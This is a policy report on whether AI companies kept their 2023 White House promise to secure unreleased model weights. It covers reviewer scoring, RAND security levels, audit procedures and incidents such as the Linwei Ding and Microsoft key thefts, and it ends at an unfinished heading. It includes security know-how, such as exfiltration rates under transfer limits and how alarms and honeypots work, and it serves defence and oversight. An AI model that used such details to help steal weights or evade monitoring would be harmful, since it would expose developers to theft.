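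Secrecy is a bigger problem for the weights commitment than for most of the others. The authors agree that complete openness could undermine security, but they point out that each indicator was met by at least one company. Other companies could therefore probably publish more without harming themselves. The authors call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

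The argument works well for the amount of detail the scoring required. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because a policy indicated that a programme existed, and a thief learns almost nothing from that. IBM or Nvidia could have confirmed as much about their own models in one sentence. But the point doesn't show whether the programme works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what it monitors, how often it raises an alarm and what happens next, and a company has much better reasons to withhold those details.

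The reviewers were also fairly generous. They gave points for constructive steps that met what they considered a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against those steps. Their example is Meta, which got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Similarly, a company could get the point for access to weights because it had one strict rule, even if it left another route to the same file open.

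Yes-or-no scoring hides differences in how much detail companies gave, and the paper acknowledges that it can be reductive. OpenAI and Microsoft have identical scores, though OpenAI described an approval system in detail and Microsoft offered a few sentences. But scorers don't have to agree on whether a measure deserves six points or seven. The paper was also released with every score and its justification, the search scripts and the sources, so others can disagree with particular decisions and recalculate the results.

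Some zeros may be due to documents the search missed. According to the paper, companies take pages down or bury them deep in their websites, and its collection of hundreds of documents was not exhaustive.

The scores cover only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, about seventeen months after the first of them signed. By the time the paper appeared in October 2025, Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 security measures and Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which describes staff screening and monitoring for anomalous activity, would probably have earned it the point it missed on insider threats. Meta might still have scored zero, because its framework mostly describes what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of risk.

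### Flagship models that anyone could download

The commitment concerns unreleased weights, but the reviewers did not limit their three tests to models with unreleased weights. At the end of 2024, the flagship models of Meta (Llama 3.3), IBM (Granite 3.0), Nvidia (Nemotron-4 340B) and Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 3.5) were all open-weight.

The paper explains that it scored flagship models because the September 2023 scope clause refers to a company's most advanced model and the July clause names several flagships as examples. It also acknowledges that the commitments may cover other models. This reasoning works for most of the 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports a model's limitations. It is less convincing for weight security, because that promise covers only unreleased weights. A better question for Meta would have been how it protected Llama 3.3's weights before publication,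 or how it was protecting those of the model's successor.

The four companies did have such weights to protect, so their zeros mean something. But it is inconsistent to give Palantir full marks because the promise did not apply to it, while giving zero to companies whose scored model was outside the promise for a different reason.

The eleven companies other than Palantir and these four score 8 of 33 points, or 24% (again this report's calculation). Six of them still have zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Salesforce and Scale AI. The choice of flagship models makes the industry look somewhat worse than it should, but it does not explain why so many signatories have no points.

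### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known regular scorecard for AI companies, is of limited use on this question because its Summer 2026 edition covers only four of the sixteen White House signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The other five companies it grades are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It omits Microsoft and Amazon, which hold other developers' weights as well as their own, and all nine later signatories.

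The Future of Life Institute's ratings cover six domains, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None is devoted to security, although the institute's web page describes the ratings as covering "key safety and security domains". The protection of weights could therefore affect a grade only as part of one of these broader domains, which together contain 37 indicators. It seems to fit most naturally under safety frameworks, since policies such as Anthropic's set security standards for more capable models, but that domain has just four indicators.

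| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Weight-security points, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | 2 of 3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | 0 of 3 |

The companies rank in much the same order in both exercises. This only weakly supports the weight-security scores, because the Index measures mostly other things and companies that publish a lot tend to do well in both. An overall grade also doesn't show how well a company protects its weights. Anthropic, for example, could raise its grade by improving its information sharing without changing its protection of weights.

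The previous edition of the Index also had no separate area for security. Its results, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), covered eight companies in the same areas. The Index therefore can't show whether the protection of weights improved between the two editions.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Index's Summer 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, which gives some indication of how durable voluntary promises are. Those commitments are separate from the one on weights, and pausing is a far greater sacrifice for a company than restricting access to a file, so a retreat from one does not imply a retreat from the other. OpenAI, for example, published its most detailed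 list of weight protections in May 2026, less than two months before its overall grade in the Index fell from C+ to C.

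## Why is the promise hard to check from outside?

The outside reviewers all worked from what companies chose to publish. Better access would have helped them only partly, because the commitment lacks several things needed for any check.

### A promise without a pass mark

The White House text sets no threshold for a "robust" detection programme or an "appropriately secure" environment, so two competent examiners with full access to a company could disagree about whether it met the commitment. Suppose they had visited a signatory in January 2024 and found that 300 employees could copy its best model, and that the company logged every copy and reviewed the logs once a month. One examiner might pass the company because plenty of firms never read their logs, while the other might fail it because a theft could go unnoticed for up to a month.

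The commitment's only standard is the protection a company gives its other valuable secrets, such as source code or chip designs. This standard is hard to apply because an examiner would have to inspect how the company protects those secrets as well as how it protects the weights, and compare the two. The standard also changes whenever the company tightens or relaxes its security elsewhere, and nobody outside could see the change.

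Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish reports on their models. The White House listed safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing as topics, but not the protection of weights. It asked for a report on each significant new public release, and a report published at launch comes after much of the period in which the weights most clearly count as unreleased. In the first commitment, companies also promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in these reports. The document puts red-teaming under safety and weights under security, so companies had fair grounds for leaving weights out, although a generous reader might count guarding them as a safety procedure.

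The sixth commitment allows for sensitive material by asking companies to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The drafters could have required companies to report on how they protect weights, with the same exception. Some companies would have used the exception to withhold information, but they would still have had to publish something.

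The White House also created no mechanism to monitor the companies' public commitments or inform the public, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* describes as a key design flaw. In its announcement, the administration said it would "continue to remind" the companies of their responsibilities. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The voluntary commitments remained in place, but the officials who had promised the reminders had left office.

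The companies were therefore left to judge their own compliance, and Wang and her co-authors found that some judged it too generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the reviewers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted a bug bounty toward its commitments without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. The reviewers could dispute these claims because the material was public. A company's claim to be "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards," a phrase the paper quotes, is much harder to dispute when it concerns unreleased models.

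The last gap is that nobody recorded how the companies protected their weights when they signed in July 2023. As a simple baseline, each company could have told the government in confidence how many accounts could copy its best model and whether it monitored them. A company that went from 400 such accounts to 60 within a year would then have a change to report, but one that had 60 throughout might have kept the promise equally well without changing anything.

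To decide whether to rely on voluntary promises again, policymakers need to know if this one made a difference. That requires a baseline for how companies protected weights before the promise, which isn't needed just to check whether a company restricts access today. Even with a baseline, policymakers would have to separate the promise's effect from everything else that happened in the same year, such as the rising commercial value of the models. A comparison with developers that never signed would help a little.

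### The case for secrecy

Companies have a serious reason to keep quiet about their defences. To steal a model's weights, a thief has to find out where the company stores them, who has access, what sets off an alarm and how quickly anyone responds. Finding this out takes time, and each attempt risks discovery. A detailed public account would give the thief much of this information without the delay or the risk.

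A company might set an alarm to go off when an account moves more than 10 gigabytes in a day. While the limit is secret, an employee who wants to steal a model has to guess it, and a wrong guess may lead to arrest. If the company publishes the limit, the employee can take 9 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in under four months.

Some defences stop working once people know about them. In its 2024 study of how to secure weights, RAND suggests using honeypots, though many of its experts doubted that they work. A honeypot might be a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, so that anyone who opens it triggers an alert. Most employees should not know which honeypots exist, let alone the public. A list of the people with access to the weights is also sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide whom to recruit or blackmail.

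If every company had to disclose its security measures at once, the disclosures could help thieves choose a target, and this is probably the hardest problem to solve. If fifteen signatories confirmed that they watch for unusual copying and the sixteenth admitted that it did not, thieves would know which company to target. The rule would do the most harm to an honest company with weak security, which would give that company a motive to overstate its protections. RAND accepts that security teams know things that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally".

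But RAND also warns against leaving everything to those teams, since one team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can have consequences far beyond its employer. The case for secrecy is also limited. In its measures against criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND assumes that an attacker may have spent more time researching the system than its developers did. The measures also include testing by outsiders who see the design and the code, and a defence that fails once somebody learns its design would not pass such a test. So companies have good grounds to hide alarm limits, decoys, names and unrepaired flaws, but much weaker grounds to hide that a detection programme exists or broadly how it works.

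*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* answers the secrecy argument by noting that at least one company met each weight-security indicator. This is a good answer to companies that published nothing. OpenAI described its approval system in 2024 and published more detail in 2026, which suggests that it did not regret the first disclosure.

The reply is only a limited guide to how much companies could disclose, though. No company earned all three points on evidence, so the scores do not show that any single company could safely disclose on all three subjects. The paper also acknowledges that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with governments or other firms. The brief statements that earned points fell well short of showing that a programme works.

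### Three recommendations for better promises

The paper offers three lessons for policymakers. The first is that commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had reached it. It suggests putting the technical detail in an appendix to keep the main text readable. For access to weights, the goal might be that no single employee can copy a whole model, and the evidence might be six months of approval records. Two examiners would then be likely to reach the same verdict.

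Their second recommendation, to tailor commitments to the company or its role in the supply chain, would make checking easier and fairer. An examiner could ask a cloud provider whether its operators can reach a customer's weights, and ask the developer which researchers can copy them, without expecting either company to answer for the other.

The third recommendation is public verification. The paper proposes, for example, that each company publish a transparency report six months after signing, describing what it did for each commitment and whether it changed anything as a result. The first seven companies' reports would have been due in January 2024, while people still remembered what security had been like before the promise. The discussion also recommends periodic reports in a standard format. It cites as a model the web page where Anthropic matches its actions to its commitments, but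 notes that the page does not show that Anthropic meets the paper's criteria.

This would be a clear improvement on scattered blog posts, but it would be disclosure more than verification. Meta could have repeated its claim about information sharing in a standard report. A company could describe an excellent approval system for protecting weights even if its researchers routinely bypassed it, and readers would have no way to tell unless somebody looked at the evidence.

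### Checking against a named standard

Investors can rely on a company's accounts without seeing the invoices behind them, because an auditor checks the accounts against published rules and issues an opinion. The same arrangement could work for the security of model weights. An independent body would review the access records and test results in confidence, compare them with a public standard and publish its conclusion.

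When the companies signed, there was no established standard for securing model weights. RAND outlined one in 2024, with five security levels. For each level it described a benchmark, a set of measures that experts considered roughly the minimum. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
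| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access for relevant groups of staff only; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; logs that nobody can edit; an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult; an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
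| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels help clarify what "robust" might mean. RAND excludes insiders from the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The companies promised a programme to detect insider threats, so SL3 is the lowest level that covers everything in the commitment. A company at SL2 could stop most opportunistic hackers and still fail to meet the commitment, at least on any demanding reading of "robust".

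RAND warned, however, that the 2024 benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. They disagreed, for example, about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor who failed a company for giving 90 people access would therefore have been taking a side.

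On August 25, 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which is closer to what an auditor needs. It proposes 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, addressing 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. A company that started from nothing on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027, though the leading developers presumably already have many of them.

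RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The number of controls is not unusually high for a large organisation. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 controls in the catalogue's most demanding baseline. They include monitoring accounts for atypical use and disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, both of which apply directly to insiders. Security auditors have worked with this catalogue for years, so a company would not have to train a new kind of auditor.

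A standard of this kind can be public without helping thieves much. RAND already publishes a table of controls for model weights, including encryption and access restrictions based on a person's role and privileges. Any competent thief would already expect these controls. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers similar practical steps to organisations that use or build AI, but is not meant to replace a compliance framework.

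Even a long list of controls leaves room for interpretation. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Rules like these can contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, explains in training slides that these "organization-defined parameters" provide flexibility and help assessors judge consistently whether an organisation meets a requirement. For example, a rule might require a company to disable unused accounts after a set number of days. The company could pass an audit whether it chose 30 days or 700, although a 700-day limit would do very little. Someone other than the signatories would have to fill in the important blanks to prevent the companies from setting their own standards again.

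An auditor also should not report the result as a percentage. RAND points out that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and that a thief may need only one neglected copy of the weights. A company that met 261 of the 262 controls would score 99.6%. If the missing control left a backup unguarded, that score would be misleading, because a thief could still steal the weights.

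Standards for higher security levels have also begun to appear. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) sets out a first version for the top level, which RAND had considered out of reach two years earlier. The White House commitment does not require that level, but keeping weights in an "appropriately secure" environment will require more protection for models that major powers badly want to steal.

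Without audits, the levels mostly give outsiders a common way to state their guesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. In 2024, Jeffrey Ladish estimated that most of them were at SL2 or SL3. Both estimates may be reasonable, and security may have improved in between. But the difference between SL2 and SL3 is whether a company can handle insider threats, so which level is right matters a good deal for this promise.

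### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

The SOC 2 audits that OpenAI and Cohere cite, and OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, are already similar in basic structure to a confidential check.

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers only the design of a company's controls on one date. The Type 2 report that OpenAI cites is more useful because it also covers how the controls worked over time and lists any failures the auditor found. Customers can usually read the full report if they sign a confidentiality agreement, but the public learns only that it exists.

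An ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside body has examined how a company identifies risks to its information and how it chooses and reviews controls. The certificate covers only the parts of the company listed on it. The company keeps a document listing the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

Both audits are decent evidence of ordinary good security practice within that scope. A company that has passed probably closes the accounts of people who leave, reviews permissions from time to time and has a procedure for incidents. Insiders exploit lapses in these routines, so the audits have some value for protecting weights even if nobody designed them for that purpose.

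Neither scheme has a requirement specific to model weights, though, and the company has considerable freedom to choose which systems the audit covers. Suppose a SOC 2 report covers a chatbot that a company sells to businesses. The servers that run the chatbot hold a copy of the weights, so the auditor may well have tested some of the controls around that copy. But researchers might keep a dozen more copies on a training cluster that the audit did not cover. Even for the systems it did cover, a reader can't tell from a clean report how many people can copy a model, whether a large transfer would raise an alarm, or what sort of attacker the defences would stop.

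A more specialised auditor could probably still reuse some of the existing evidence. RAND built its SL3 controls from the NIST 800-53 catalogue, and Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* matches the controls in that catalogue to the SOC 2 criteria and ISO 27001, among many other schemes. A match shows only that two requirements deal with the same subject, so passing one would not necessarily mean passing the other.

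Companies could, with little effort, make their current certificates more informative by adding a sentence on whether the audit covered the research environment and the storage that holds unreleased weights. This would give customers and regulators important information while revealing very little that could help a thief.

### How an auditor could test the insider-threat duty

Suppose a company has an unreleased model that fills one terabyte. It says it runs a robust insider threat detection programme, and it hires an auditor to confirm this. The auditor uses RAND's 2024 benchmark for Security Level 3 (SL3), which gives more practical detail on insiders than the White House text does.

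The auditor first looks for every copy of the weights, because a company cannot monitor a copy it has forgotten about. The security team lists all the places where the weights are stored, including backups and versions saved during training, and the auditor searches the network for copies missing from the list. Under the benchmark, a company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot freely make their own copies.

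Next comes the list of people with access. The auditor should take it directly from the system that grants permissions, since a manager's spreadsheet may be out of date, and compare it with personnel records to find people who have left or changed jobs. RAND suggests limits for different kinds of access:

- at most 100 people who may run any code they like on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out
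- at most 50 who may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- at most 20 who may make copies.

For a sample of names, the auditor asks which task requires the access and who approved it.

RAND gives the example of limiting each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte file of weights. But a thief can store each weight less precisely and still have a model that works well. If the company uses 16 bits for each weight and the thief keeps only 4, the file shrinks to 250 gigabytes, which one person could remove in about 21 years. Fifty researchers acting together, or one hacker with fifty researchers' passwords, would need five months. The auditor therefore has to check that the company tracks the total data leaving through all accounts, as well as the amount leaving through each one.

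Personnel measures are less technical. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The auditor can check the dates in a sample of files. The auditor can also usefully ask what happened when employees reported a colleague, since a warning is wasted if nobody responds to it. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that ended in a conviction for taking data from an employer, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

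Then the auditor asks for every alert about the weights over the past six months and the notes on how staff handled each one. If there were no alerts, there may have been nothing to detect, or the alert system may be broken. The auditor can check by staging a theft. RAND's benchmark calls for a skilled outside team with employee credentials, so that it starts with an insider's access. The team might try to copy a harmless file of the same size as the model late on a Saturday, while the auditor records whether anybody notices and how long it takes. This is the best single piece of evidence because it tests the programme in operation.

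Very little of this material could safely go on a website, but a useful summary could.

| Subject | What the auditor sees in confidence | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Locations and results of the network search | Whether the audit covered every copy found |
| Access | Names, roles and approvals | Whether the number of people was within the limit |
| Screening | Personnel files | The share of staff with access whose screening was up to date |
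| Alerts | Alarm settings and investigations | Whether monitoring ran throughout the period |
| Staged theft | Route, method and time to detection | Whether staff detected it, once any flaw was repaired |

The published conclusion could fit on a page. It would name the auditor, the version of the standard, the months examined and the systems covered, and list any serious failures. The company could have a fixed period to repair a failure before the auditor published it, to avoid alerting attackers to a weakness they could still exploit. Without a deadline, a company could keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repairs.

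*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how an industry could organise such checks for itself. It draws on seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to sketch a certification scheme for AI developers. An outside assessor would audit each company, a committee would review the result, and a public register would list the companies that passed. Companies that failed would have to follow a plan to correct the fault, and could lose their certificate or have the failure made public.

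This scheme is the closest model for a checkable version of the White House promise, because companies would join by choice. But Mitch and colleagues rate the likelihood of compliance as only medium to low, because firms would have little reason to join beyond their reputations. The companies with the weakest security would have the most to lose from an audit and could stay away unless a law or an agreement obliged them to take part. Mitch and colleagues also describe a stricter scheme, in which the government inspects developers, runs its own penetration tests and protects whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers could matter a lot for insider threats, because the people who know about lapses such as unread logs usually work at the company.

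Audits carry their own risks. An auditor whom the company pays and may hire again has some incentive to be lenient. Auditors with access to internal systems also become potential insider threats, and RAND mentions their credentials as a possible starting point for a cyberattack. It would be safer for auditors to examine the evidence on the company's premises and machines and take no copies, especially of any list of who can access the weights.

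## Do known thefts and breaches show whether the promise was kept?

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of unreleased weights from any of the sixteen signatories since they signed, or publicly alleged that a particular unreleased model was stolen from them.

A confirmed theft would not prove that a company broke its promise, because the signatories promised to invest in safeguards, not to prevent every theft. A foreign intelligence service might steal weights from a company that met all four duties. The absence of a theft would not prove compliance either, since a company might neglect all four duties and lose nothing because nobody tried to steal its weights. An incident is most useful as evidence when investigators work out how the thief got in, who had access and whether any alarm went off.

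Incidents from before July 2023 can't show that a company broke the promise, because it hadn't made it yet. But those from just before that date give some idea of how well the signatories protected their secrets when they signed, which nobody recorded.

### OpenAI's discussion forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this on July 4, 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. If so, the hacker took no weights. Paganini (2024), in *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*, adds that the hacker could not access the company's source code either.

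OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. That was three months before the White House ceremony, so the intrusion did not break the promise. The intrusion also involved conversations, which the commitment does not cover, although a thief could learn from such conversations where a company keeps its models.

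OpenAI kept the intrusion from the public for about fifteen months and did not notify law enforcement. According to Verdict, its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. If OpenAI's only test had been whether customer information was stolen, it could also have kept quiet about stolen model weights, though it might well have treated so serious a loss differently.

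Fortune (2024) reported that, in the same week, an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted, and that OpenAI fixed the fault. Anyone could download and inspect the app, but outsiders could not inspect the forum, so the public learned of that intrusion only because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI has disputed his description of its security. Without access records or test results, these conflicting accounts don't establish how well OpenAI protected its weights.

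In September 2026, International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported a more recent break-in, in which researchers at the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. Reaching the code does not mean they reached the weights, which OpenAI says it keeps in storage with its own approval rules. But the test suggests that, three years after the promise, a skilled outsider could still reach some of the company's valuable secrets.

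### Linwei Ding and Google's insider detection

The best-documented case of an insider stealing from a signatory is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. The last of these came eighty days before Google signed the commitments.

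Ding took documents about Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He took more than two thousand pages, according to the Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets described in the release do not include model weights.

The case is still relevant to the promise because the White House text required companies to guard weights against insiders as strongly as they guard their most valuable trade secrets. The designs of Google's AI supercomputers are surely among those secrets, so the way Google protected them gives outsiders a rare look at the standard it promised to apply to weights.

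The protection was good as designed. According to the indictment, Google restricted these secrets to employees whose duties related to them, logged file transfers, and monitored data leaving its network. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious behaviour. The security team was supposed to get an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

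Limiting access by job function did not stop Ding, because his job required access. He copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. According to the indictment, this method helped him escape immediate detection.

#### How Google found out

Google first detected one of Ding's uploads in December 2023, more than four months after it signed the commitment. On December 2, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google had detected this by December 8, when one of its investigators questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the two Chinese companies he was involved with.

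Google learned on about December 29 that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of one of these companies, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, more than nineteen months after the first and almost eight months after the last one in that series. Surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. If Ding was also working online from China on those days, the alert for mismatched locations should have gone off.

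Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. The download therefore came after he had signed the statement about deleting everything, during the three weeks between the interview and the full search. A search of his history on December 8 could have exposed the earlier uploads before he downloaded the material.

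The case is mixed evidence on whether Google met its duty to detect insider threats. After signing the commitment, Google caught a new upload fairly quickly, within six days, and it had kept enough records to reconstruct transfers from nineteen months earlier. But it had missed a long series of uploads, and it still hadn't found the stolen files in Ding's account in October 2023, when Google DeepMind told the British government about its group for insider threats.

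It is hard to say whether Google would have caught a theft of weights. The two thousand pages Ding took would come to about 6 megabytes as plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. A 140-gigabyte file of weights is over twenty thousand times as large and could not be pasted into a note-taking program. An alarm for large transfers might therefore catch the theft of a model but miss Ding's copying. His case does show that Google's monitoring could miss a patient insider who kept the transfers small.

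#### The outcome in court

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He ruled that the evidence could not prove that when Ding was taking the files in 2022 and 2023, he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

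The theft convictions stood, and at the sentencing on September 1, Chhabria called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported that Ding received a prison term of one day less than twelve months, two years of supervised release and an order to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

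The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry objected, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

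### The intrusions at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that it was a legitimate user. Microsoft was still countering the hack the week before it signed the commitment. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the case. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the theft of emails, about 60,000 of them from the State Department alone, but does not describe any theft of weights.

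Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023, ten days before it signed the commitments, so this did not break the promise either. But signing keys, which the Board called a cloud company's "cryptographic crown jewels", are similar to model weights. Both are valuable digital secrets that a thief can copy without removing the original.

Microsoft failed to notice the theft of the key. The State Department noticed unusual access to its email on June 15 and alerted Microsoft the next day. The department detected the access because it had paid for a premium service that recorded which emails people opened, and had written its own alarm to check those records. Customers without the service did not have that log.

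Microsoft then tested 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, including theft by an insider. When the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when they had obtained it. It suspected a connection to a 2021 intrusion by the same group, but had no specific evidence. In that intrusion, the hackers had used the compromised laptop of an engineer from a newly acquired company. If Microsoft was right, the hackers may have had the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

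Stolen weights would be even harder to trace, because a thief can run the model on their own machines. The thieves had to use the key on Microsoft's service, where a customer could spot them.

#### Microsoft's account of itself

The Board also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for more than six months. On September 6, 2023, after signing the commitments, Microsoft wrote in a post that the thieves had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file a computer saves when its system fails. In November it told the Board that it had found no such file containing the key, but it corrected the post only on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

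The companies' reports on weights could be wrong in the same way, since a company can publish a mistaken account of its own security in good faith and then fail to correct it. The Board could discover Microsoft's mistake because it interviewed 20 organisations and Microsoft answered its questions. It had no power to punish anyone, according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*. Nobody has carried out a comparable public investigation of how a signatory protects weights.

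The Board concluded that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The Cambridge-led reviewers had called the company's security controls excellent after reading its AI policy. Both groups could be right, since the Board examined Microsoft's email login systems rather than its AI policy, but the Board reached its harsher conclusion after questioning the company.

A separate intrusion may be more relevant to weights. In January 2024, six months after signing the commitment, Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for another state had entered its network. According to the Board, which did not investigate the case itself, they reached highly sensitive corporate email accounts, source code repositories and internal systems. There is no public finding that the hackers reached weights, but "internal systems" is a broad term that could include systems that stored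 them, and Microsoft held OpenAI's most powerful models as well as its own.

### Copying a model without taking its weights

American officials and companies often use the word "stealing" for distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model learns to imitate some of the original's behaviour, but this is not a theft of weights, because the new model has its own and the original's never leave the first company's servers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

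In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with the model, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee in February 2026. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described distillation as stealing, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported.

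The fraudulent accounts also involve unauthorised use, which means getting answers from a model in breach of the developer's rules. OpenAI complained of unauthorised resellers and of services that relay requests to hide their origin. Not everyone who uses these routes is training a rival model, and some may only want a service that the developer doesn't offer in their country.

| Act | What the person gets | Can the developer stop it afterwards? | Does the commitment cover it? |
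|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model itself, to run or alter anywhere | No | Yes, for unreleased weights in scope |
| Distillation | Answers with which to train a different model | It can block further questions but can't recall the answers | No |
| Unauthorised use | Answers through an account that breaks the rules | Yes, by closing the account | No |

A company could guard its weights perfectly and still suffer large-scale distillation, because distillation uses the answers the company has to give its customers. The accusations of 2026 are therefore not evidence that a signatory broke the promise. If anything, they are weak evidence that the accused companies did not have Claude's weights, since a company that had them would have less need to ask the model millions of questions. Someone else, such as an intelligence service, could still have stolen the weights without sharing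 them with commercial developers.

Outsiders also cannot tell from a rival's model whether its developer stole anything. Transformer pointed out that nobody knew how much of the ability of Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. Theft might also explain some of a model's ability without leaving a recognisable sign.

### Why the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence

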